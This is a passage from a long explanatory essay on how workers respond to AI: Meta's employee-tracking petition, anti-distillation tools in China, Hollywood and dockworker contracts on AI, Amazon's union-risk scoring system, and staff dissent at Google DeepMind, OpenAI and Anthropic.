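By early June more than 1,500 employees had signed the petition, and Meta made some concessions. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that they could ask for an exemption, though Quartz says the changes stopped short of broad opt-outs. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting, saying that models improve by watching skilled people work.

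Then an employee reported that everyone at the company could access the recordings. They included private conversations and performance information, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). On 22 June Meta announced that it was pausing the programme and said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly. Bosworth later admitted to staff that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

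Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that MCI was still suspended in September, by which time the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled MCI but indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it used the recordings to train any models, so the protesters may have stopped the collection too late to prevent an agent from being trained on their habits.

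The petition probably led to the 30-minute pauses, and the security report to the suspension. Months of protest may have made the leak harder for Meta to dismiss, but its American employees had little leverage. The software collected data from their ordinary work, so withholding it meant stopping work shortly before or after a mass layoff. Between 2 and 3 per cent of the workforce signed the petition. European employees avoided the tracking without having to petition.

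In Britain, Meta employees began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers. One organiser told Bansal that they needed 500 sign-ups to gain recognition. By mid-June they had hundreds, and the organiser was hoping for thousands.

### Copying colleagues in China

Chinese companies have asked staff to help "distil" their skills into AI agents. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes this practice and a tool that helps with it, colleague.skill, which spread quickly online. Nexairi's *What is workflow distillation and why are companies doing it* reports that Hancheng Cao, who studies AI and work at Emory University, told MIT Technology Review that firms learn from this which parts of a job they can standardise and which still need human judgement.

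Within a week of colleague.skill's success, a developer named Deng Xiaoxian released anti-distillation.skill. When a manager asks an employee to document her work, she can run the document through the tool, which replaces the valuable parts with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeps the original for her. The tool drew more than four million views in four days. Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* reports that Deng opposes malicious uses of AI, not AI itself. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers identify which of their skills are hardest to replace, so they can hand over only the standard procedures.

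This is an old tactic. The machinists Taylor studied also kept their best methods from the people timing them. A document full of platitudes may satisfy a manager who only counts documents, but an agent that learned from it will soon give bad answers, and the employee may then have to explain why. The four million views also don't show how many people have handed in a doctored document. An analyst quoted in PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* saw far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, so the tool's popularity is poor evidence of a general revolt.

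### Unions, dismissals and lawsuits

Moderators and data workers have formed unions despite employers' reprisals. In 2019, Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, after he organised his colleagues. On 1 May 2023, about 150 moderators working for contractors of Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI met in Nairobi to launch the African Content Moderators Union, according to Wikipedia. In the United States, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI in August 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the federal labour board that the company had fired them for speaking up. Also that August, TikTok announced hundreds of redundancies among its London moderators about a week before they were due to vote on union recognition. The union called this union-busting, while TikTok said it was reorganising.

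Workers have sometimes obtained through the courts what their employers refused them. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, Meta argued that the courts had no power over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Motaung and 185 other former moderators could pursue their cases. The ruling came five years after Motaung lost his job and decided only where he could sue.

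Writers have done better with copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on books a company had bought lawfully was fair use. The settlement therefore penalized Anthropic for how it got the books and gave authors no general right to refuse the use of their books for training.

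What departing workers can negotiate depends largely on whether the law requires a company to deal with them as a group. More than 600 people laid off by Oracle signed a letter asking for better severance, and they claim that the company used them to train AI systems before firing them. Bansal reports that Oracle would accept only individual letters, which the workers also sent, without result. People Matters' *Meta joins Microsoft and Google in offering employees voluntary exit packages* describes Meta negotiating with employee representatives in France over about 100 voluntary departures, because the procedure it chose requires a collective agreement. The terms under discussion included 2.15 months' pay for each year of service.

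### Withholding and spoiling data

People who aren't employees of an AI company can try to stop it from using their work. After Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, agreed in 2024 to supply its archive to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their old answers. The site restored the answers and suspended several users. Website owners can also block the programs that collect training text, and in July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began blocking them by default for new customers. Blocking protects new work but doesn't affect copies that companies already hold.

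Artists have tried to make their pictures less useful to companies that take them without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade, which make changes to an image that people hardly notice but that mislead models trained on it. In 2025 another group of researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects these changes and largely removes them. Companies can keep improving such tools, but an artist who protected a picture in 2024 can't update the copies that companies have already downloaded.

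Withholding also suffers from a problem of numbers. Suppose a company records $n$ claims clerks at work, and the agent it trains on the recordings is worth, in millions of dollars,

$$V(n) = 10\left(1 - e^{-n/200}\right)$$

The formula is invented, but, as is usual, each extra clerk teaches the agent less than the one before. With 1,000 clerks, the agent is worth about $9.93 million, or $9,930 per clerk. If one clerk refuses, the company loses about $340. If half refuse, it loses only 8 per cent of the agent's value. Even if 900 refuse, the agent is still worth $3.9 million.

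A clerk who licensed her recordings alone could therefore expect no more than $340, because losing them would cost the company only that much, but all thousand clerks together could bargain over the whole $9.93 million. This is an argument for collective licences over individual ones. It also explains why a company would hardly worry about its supply of data if one employee in forty signed a petition.

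### Who is hard to replace

Scarce experts have what Erik Olin Wright called structural power because they are hard to replace. A company that needs someone to check a proof or a merger model can't ask whoever is online, so it pays $150 an hour. General raters, who do tasks such as comparing polite letters, lack this power because they compete with people in many countries and increasingly with AI. They also have trouble building associational power, which comes from organizing, because they often work from home under confidentiality agreements, without knowing who else is on the project.

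But experts have less reason to organise, because they can usually go back to a better job if they dislike the terms. Their advantage may also be temporary. They sell examples of how to do their work, and once a model can do that work reliably, the company needs fewer experts. Quitting individually won't stop this, because the company only has to replace the person who left.

General raters might have some leverage because only a few companies organise their work. The Next Web reports that a data breach at Mercor in April 2026 led to a temporary freeze on some of Meta's data work. If a security failure at one supplier can interrupt training, a strike there might too. But strikers would first have to find one another and agree to stop work, and Mercor could meanwhile offer their tasks to other contractors.

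## Strikes, contracts and quiet refusal where AI is introduced

Workers in an office or a factory can find one another more easily than people who rate chatbot answers from home, and many already have a union. When their employer brings in AI, they may want to stop it, govern how it is used, or share the gains. The insurer's ten clerks could try to stop it by demanding that no agent ever settle a claim. They could govern its use by letting the agent draft letters but insisting that a clerk sign every rejection. Or they could let the insurer use the agent as it likes and ask for a four-day week on full pay as their share of the gains. A union that wants a share may begin by threatening to block the technology, so its opening demand doesn't reliably show what it would accept.

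Many Luddites objected to how employers used machines, despite their reputation for hating the machines themselves. The Nottinghamshire Luddites of 1811 and 1812 were framework knitters, who earned their living on stocking frames, a machine already more than two centuries old. They broke the frames of employers who cut rates, hired people without an apprenticeship or sold shoddy stockings cut from wide cloth, and they often left a neighbour's identical frame alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, fit the reputation better because they wanted the new shearing frames gone. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and machines took over the croppers' trade despite their resistance.

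### Hollywood's writers and actors

Before the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, the writers' union asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts in a writer's place, and that nobody feed writers' scripts into a system that generates new versions. August (2023), a member of the union's negotiating committee, explained both requests in *My history with AI*. The strike began on 2 May and led to a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

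The writers won most of the first demand. The Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* gives the example of a studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay and offers her the fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, the studio has to treat her as the first writer, so it can generate a draft but can't use it to pay her less. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports that a studio also can't require a writer to use AI.

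The Writers Guild of America had previously only reserved the right to argue that existing agreements or laws forbade training AI on writers' work. Its 2026 basic contract with the studios, the MBA, goes slightly further. The union's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* says that a company must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then request a discussion, including about pay. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años con* (2026) overstates this as an agreement to negotiate, but correctly adds that the studios made no commitment to pay. According to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, the clause covers licences to third parties for publicly available systems, so a studio that trained its own private model on its scripts would apparently owe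 the union no notice under the clause.

In 2026 the writers' health fund was a more urgent problem than AI. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reports that the fund lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024 because of rising costs and a shortage of work after the strike. The strike that won the AI rules had thus left the union needing money from the same employers. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the union accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three to secure a projected $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. The contract runs until May 2030, so the writers face a long wait for another chance to bargain over AI. Meanwhile, staff at the union's western branch had been on strike for two months, partly over AI protections for themselves.

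Hollywood's actors struck for 118 days in 2023 and won what their union, SAG-AFTRA, called the first "consent and compensation guardrails" on AI. These mainly concerned digital replicas, which copy a particular actor's voice or appearance. By 2026 the actors were also worried about synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, a generated character that doesn't copy any particular actor. Observers expected the union to demand that productions using synthetic performers pay into a fund the amount human actors would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that studio sources called this "Tilly Tax" a nonstarter.

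Under the contract, a studio that wants to use a synthetic performer in a role a person could play must notify the union and bargain with it. The studio must show that the synthetic would bring "significant additional value" over both a union actor in person and a replica of one. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the wage the studio saved. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty deters studios. He expects each case to take about a month, which is a problem for a producer who has already booked a soundstage. But the uncertainty also hurts the union, because an arbitrator who interprets the phrase loosely could allow many more synthetics, whereas a tax on synthetics would have cost every studio that used one.

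The actors' union SAG-AFTRA says that its 2025 commercials contract forbids training AI on performers' data without their consent and removes the economic advantage of using synthetic performers.

The 2026 film and television contract newly bars producers from using a digital replica to replace a performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. This term matters especially to the argument about labour that can't strike, because without it a studio could have kept filming with a copy of an actor who was on the picket line. Members approved the contract by more than 90 per cent, although only about 19 per cent voted, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

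### Cranes, wards and robots

About 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, wanted pay rises and a ban on automated cranes, including semi-automated ones, which still need a human operator for part of the job. It won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The contract, which members ratified in February 2025, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports bring in semi-automated cranes. According to press accounts at the time, each of these cranes had to come with at least one additional union job.

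Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, notes that this union has said very little about AI in public, while its west coast counterpart has condemned AI that would "surveil, discipline, and displace workers". A union's public statements can evidently differ a good deal from its contracts. In 1960 the west coast union let employers introduce machinery almost freely in return for a $29 million fund, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The deal clearly shared the gains with workers, although it did less for people who might have become dockworkers later.

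American nurses are fighting hospitals over software that estimates how many hours of care each patient needs. If the software estimates that a ward needs 32 hours of care during an eight-hour shift, a hospital that follows it schedules four nurses. If the patients actually need 40 hours, the ward is one nurse short. Nurses argue that the software misses things an experienced nurse would see. Hsu reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that National Nurses United has got some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but hasn't been able to stop their use. Such negotiation achieves more if it lets nurses overrule the estimate, rather than only complain about it.

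The union at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai took a harder line at first. In January 2026, Hyundai showed off Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The union replied that "not a single Atlas robot" would be allowed onto the factory floor, according to *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026). It also said it would not tolerate a push to introduce the robots without its agreement, so it was demanding a veto rather than a permanent ban.

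The union backed this with figures reported in BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce*. It estimated that covering a robot's 24-hour day would take three workers, each paid about 100 million won a year. Chea gives the market's estimate of an Atlas's price as around 200 million won. If the robot did three people's work, it would pay for itself in eight months, before maintenance and electricity. Its battery lasts only about four hours, but the robot can change it in three minutes, so it would lose less than 20 minutes a day. The main doubt is about what work it can do, since Hyundai plans to have it sequencing parts in 2028 and assembling components only by 2030.

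Chea contrasts Hyundai's union with strong European unions that have put up little resistance to humanoid robots. One of Chea's examples is a BMW plant in South Carolina that has no union.

That summer the Hyundai workers held 60 hours of strikes, including their first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, while Hyundai said more than 1 trillion, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. By either estimate, few workers have this much structural power, and the Hyundai workers used it mostly to win money. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* gives the union's estimate that the deal is worth 40.84 million won to each member this year, or about 1.6 trillion won for all 39,638 members.

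On robots, the company agreed to share information about new projects and to hold "further discussions" about jobs when it rolls out new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). Three weeks after the vote, Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, described a centre in Georgia where Hyundai trains Atlas robots. Hyundai plans to use about 25,000 of them on Hyundai and Kia lines around the world. The centre had begun pilot operations in June, during the wage talks. The Korean union cannot stop work there by striking in Ulsan.

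The main terms differ in how far they tie the employer's hands:

| Workers | Binding on the employer | Only notice or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | No lower fee for reworking an AI draft; no compulsory use of AI | Licensing scripts for AI training |
| Hollywood actors | Consent and pay for replicas; no replicas in place of strikers; arbitration over synthetic performers | None of the main AI terms |
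| East and Gulf coast dockworkers | No fully automated equipment; added jobs with semi-automated cranes | None of the main automation terms |
| Hyundai workers in Korea | 500 new technical workers by 2028 | New projects and their effect on jobs |

Employers seem more willing to make binding promises when they can predict the consequences. TheWrap reports that studios have always been reluctant to agree to contract language on technology without an established record of use. This puts unions at a disadvantage, because employers may already depend on a technology by the time it has such a record. The actors' arbitration clause is an attempt to avoid this problem by establishing in advance who will make later decisions.

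### Why unions disagree about data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction until the United States has federal safeguards on AI. According to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, National Nurses United and unions of professors and flight attendants support the bill. The building trades unions oppose any moratorium, and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has asked its 900,000 members to lobby their representatives against one.

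Electricians are paid to wire a data centre regardless of what it later runs, while nurses gain nothing from the construction and may have their night-shift staffing set by software running there. Their unions would probably disagree even if they had identical opinions about AI. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, warns that data centres will bring a short burst of good union jobs and eliminate many long-term jobs elsewhere. Don Slaiman of the IBEW told Hsu that his union has contracts extending years ahead and that its members will be upgrading the equipment for years to come. Both could be right, since electricians could keep their jobs while office workers lose theirs.

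Members' interests don't fully explain National Nurses United's position. The union also objects to data centres on environmental and public health grounds, and the bill's moratorium on building them wouldn't remove the software hospitals already use. It would give AI companies a reason to accept safeguards, because they couldn't build until the safeguards existed.

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions, has to speak for both nurses and electricians. Its president, Liz Shuler, wants "guardrails" but not a moratorium. She cites a survey of 1,200 workers in which 95 per cent wanted people, not AI, to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94 per cent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. These findings are good arguments for rules on AI at work, but they don't show whether those workers would rather not have it there at all.

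The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, have sought a legal ban on driverless trucks, probably because the trucks would take over a driver's whole job. California's legislature passed a bill to ban self-driving trucks without a human aboard, but Mills Rodrigo reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twice. The American Federation of Teachers instead accepted $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre to train teachers in AI. Lois Weiner, a teacher union activist, complained to Truthout that the union's leaders had decided this without an informed debate among members. Relying on AI companies to fund the centre may also make it harder for the union to oppose them.

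### Refusing without saying so

Workers who can't win a contract term can still refuse individually. A clerk can leave the AI claims agent closed, open it but do the work by hand, or give it instructions so vague that its drafts are useless. All three fit the economist Thorstein Veblen's description of sabotage as a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase he borrowed from radical trade unionists.

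Many of the figures on how common quiet refusal is come from companies with something to sell. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, reported in 2025 that 31 per cent of the employees it surveyed were "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, but it counted refusing to use the tools as sabotage. Writer has a commercial interest in alarming executives about resistance, because it can then offer them software that staff will like better. Howdy.com, a recruitment company, reported in the same year that about one worker in six pretended to use AI. Neither figure separates workers who object to AI from those who find the tools slow.

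Independent research suggests that many workers who don't use AI are not avoiding it in protest. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations where ChatGPT could be useful. They found in 2024 that employers' restrictions and a need for training often held people back. In a larger study in 2025, they found that 83 per cent of workers used chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent when their employer didn't. Denmark has strong unions and generous unemployment benefits, so workers elsewhere may have more reason to fear AI and avoid it.

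Some people also avoid AI to protect their reputation. In an experiment by the economist David Almog, freelancers followed an AI system's recommendations less often when their evaluator could see that they had done so. Deliberately poor input is even harder to measure, because a prompt written badly on purpose looks like any other bad prompt.

Employers can respond by requiring workers to use AI and tracking how often they do. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who didn't start using AI coding tools within about a week and had no good excuse. This pressure also encourages workers to pretend. If the insurer judges clerks by how often they use the agent, they can raise their count by giving it tasks unrelated to their work.

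An insurance clerk who settles claims by hand and tells her manager that the AI agent did it gives him evidence that the agent can do her job. Simply not using the agent is safer in that way, but riskier if the insurer records who uses it. Neither tactic will win her any concessions, because she would have to admit that she was refusing to use the agent before she could offer to stop in exchange for something.

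### Whether bargaining changes anything

Workers seem to fare better where employers consult them. In a 2022 OECD survey of about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in finance and manufacturing, workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. But employers that consult staff may well treat them better in other ways too, so consultation may not be the cause.

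German works councils, which employees elect to deal with management inside a firm, provide a stronger test because they have legal powers. Management needs a council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce equipment that can monitor staff. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but that councils encouraged it where many employees did physically demanding work. This is what one would expect if employees dislike being monitored but welcome machines that reduce heavy labour.

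The pattern is different again in Europe, where Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini examined more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. Both studies used data from before the spread of language models, and neither measured whether workers got a larger share of the gains.

Some of the clearest evidence concerns monitoring. In 2023 Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady described how worker representatives at call centres in Germany and Norway used their legal rights and data protection law to limit how managers monitored individuals. This would have been much harder for a union with only a right to be notified.

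### Amazon's forecasts of unrest

Employers can also use AI to find out where workers might organise. In October 2026 the press reported on a system at Amazon called Atlas (unrelated to Hyundai's robot). The details come from training documents that Amazon had to hand over in a legal dispute with Unifor, a Canadian union.

According to Truthout's *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, Atlas combines hundreds of pieces of information about each warehouse, including injuries, staff turnover, local minimum wages, distance to sites with union activity, and indoor temperature. It also analyses comments on Amazon's internal message board and on Reddit. Atlas gives each site a score, which IBTimes UK's *Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* says runs from 100 to 900, with low scores for the sites most at risk. Amazon sorts the sites into five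 tiers, from Tier 5, where it sees no immediate risk, to Tier 1, where it thinks union activity is imminent.

etailment's *Amazon* (2026) reports that a response team should reach a Tier 1 site within 24 hours and concentrate on undecided and influential employees. In the 2024 documents Amazon had 16 warehouses in Tier 1 and considered the threat serious enough for a team at four of them. At one site on Staten Island, the leading complaints were about toilet breaks, equipment, rest breaks, managers and temperature.

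Amazon says that the system works at the level of a building, does not track individuals' opinions or union membership, and helps it find where workers need support. It also says that it no longer uses the name Atlas and doesn't currently use the system in Britain. Fixing a problem such as poor heating would require some of the same data, but not a count of signed union cards, which Amazon's documents class as a "high severity" event. Workers who know that their complaints feed such a score have a reason to keep them off the message board, which would make the system worse at detecting both workplace problems and union organising.

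Nobody outside Amazon knows how accurate the forecasts are or what difference they made. Two British warehouses were in Tier 1, one of them near Coventry. Gerke recalls in *KI-Überwachung* that the GMB union lost a recognition vote in July 2024 by 28 votes, with about 2,600 people taking part. A response team could have produced that result by changing only a few dozen minds, though there is no evidence that one did. Two workers are now planning legal action over Amazon's practices. TechRadar's *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system* notes that British law protects people from discrimination for joining a union, but Amazon does not appear to have broken that law.

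British Columbia's labour board certified Unifor at an Amazon warehouse near Vancouver in 2025 after finding that the company had interfered in the union drive. It later ordered binding arbitration when bargaining stalled. In November 2026 the arbitrator imposed the first union contract at an Amazon warehouse in North America, with pay of up to 29 Canadian dollars an hour by the end of its three-year term, according to Engadget's *Amazon workers around the world plan strikes and protests on Black Friday*. Amazon called the process unfair and said it would go to court if necessary. Workers at its JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022, and Amazon is still contesting an order to bargain with them.

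## Employees of AI companies as a check on owners

Amazon can replace a warehouse worker within days, but an AI company has far more trouble replacing the researchers who train its models. Few people can do the work, and rival companies want to hire them. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the technology also changes so quickly that a model may be obsolete before a recruit has learned to work on it. She reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it hasn't laid anyone off in years. These employees also know how their company trains its models, and many own shares in it.

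### How many people it takes to stop an owner

Owners need employees to align a model. Suppose an owner wanted its model to omit the right of appeal from every rejection letter it wrote for an insurer. Employees would have to write the rule, produce training examples, adjust the reward model and test the result. If they all refused, the owner couldn't make the change, whatever its legal rights over the weights. On this argument, staff have a veto over what a model is aligned to.

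An owner doesn't need every employee's cooperation to change a model. If the change takes 20 people and the company employs 1,000 who could make it, 980 can refuse without preventing it. They can still threaten to leave or to stop their other work, and the owner then has to decide whether the change is worth losing that work. This is weaker than a veto, and its effect depends on how many people act and how much the owner would lose by giving in. One employee with good evidence can publicise the change, but this achieves little unless customers, colleagues or regulators object.

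### Google's military contracts, 2018 and 2026

In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, fewer than one in twenty, signed a letter about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. That June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

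Giving in cost Google little at the time. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though internal emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year, and Google's parent company had taken in more than $100 billion the year before. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. It has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. Google could withdraw the pledge without asking the staff who had won it because it was not a contract.

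In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but it went ahead. Fewer people signed than in 2018, and in 2024 Google had fired staff who held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Mint notes that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted comparable terms, so a researcher who left in protest had fewer places to go. Anthropic had refused such terms and was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon as a result.

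### A union at DeepMind

In May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's existing members at DeepMind in London voted to seek union recognition for a group of at least 1,000 employees. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the abandoned pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

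Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The organisers left the talks believing that managers weren't taking them seriously. On 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December staff expected to vote soon.

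Even if the DeepMind staff win, Google may not have to discuss military contracts with them. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, and DeepMind argues that the staff could bargain only over things like hours and holiday pay. An individual right to refuse projects looks easier to win than the other demands, because it concerns an employee's own duties, but Google could then give the project to someone willing to do it.

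The organisers have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve core products such as Gemini significantly. A manager can see that a clerk has settled no claims today, but cannot tell whether a researcher is deliberately holding back good ideas. The indeterminacy of labour is close to its greatest in research. This difficulty in detecting a strike would protect the strikers from punishment, but they would have to announce the strike for Google to know what they wanted.

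### What shares do to dissent

Employees at OpenAI have exercised more power than employees at Google. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four remaining directors left the board.

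The threat worked because almost everyone made it and because they had somewhere else to work. But Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back too. The directors the staff defeated had a duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to shareholders, so in this case employees removed a check on the investors. Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

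Money may not have been the employees' main reason for signing the letter. The board explained its decision so badly that an employee with no shares could have thought the directors incompetent. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. The case shows how much power staff can have when they want the same thing as investors, but it is little guide to what happens when the two groups disagree.

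Shares also give employees a financial reason to oppose caution that lowers the company's value. If a researcher earns $400,000 a year and holds $2 million of her employer's stock, she loses a year's pay when the company holds back a risky model and its value falls by a fifth. The insurer's clerk, who owns no shares in the model's supplier, loses nothing. Steinhorn gives stock options as one reason unions are weak in technology, where 3.7 per cent of American computer and mathematical workers belong to one, compared with about 10 per cent in other industries.

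Once the researcher has sold her shares, the effect can reverse, because she can afford to resign. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 will make it much easier for its staff to sell. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That week, Zvi noted in the newsletter *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, had pledged to donate his equity. But employees can be loyal without shares. One DeepMind organiser, who works for a rival and so is hardly neutral, told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were "Dario-pilled", meaning that they followed their chief executive, Dario Amodei, without much question.

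### A protest the owners joined

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,200. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

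Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories made no demand of their employers and didn't threaten to stop work. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many insiders fear, but it provides almost no evidence about whether staff can make an owner do something it doesn't want to do.

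It also explains why owners might welcome it. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, in case its rivals overtake it, so a rule for everyone would harm it less than slowing down alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was less charitable, describing Amodei's later proposals for regulation as "regulatory capture", because large companies can bear the fixed costs of new rules and start-ups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

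Employees could in principle get round the companies' problem without a government. If researchers at every leading laboratory stopped work at the same time, none of those laboratories would gain on the others. The letter doesn't propose this, and it would take far more organisation than collecting signatures.

By early December there were still no new laws. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described alarm inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that some staff wanted to stop training new models and some feared that executives would put profit first. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next large model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Staff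 pressure may have contributed, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the staff made.

Owners have been much more receptive to worries about AI escaping control than to complaints about their customers. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, thinks that attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. A company can agree that all companies should slow down without losing anything until they do, whereas giving up a Pentagon contract costs it money immediately.

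### Leaving and speaking out

Liguori was one of at least three DeepMind researchers who resigned over military work in 2026. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Andreas Kirsch left in October and said Google seemed largely unable to monitor how the military used its models after delivery.

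Resigning draws attention, but it removes the people most willing to object, a problem the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind, had helped organise the union drive and a demonstration outside the office. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* recounts that she began a one-woman stoppage the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She now thinks petitions were not enough and staff should have gone on strike.

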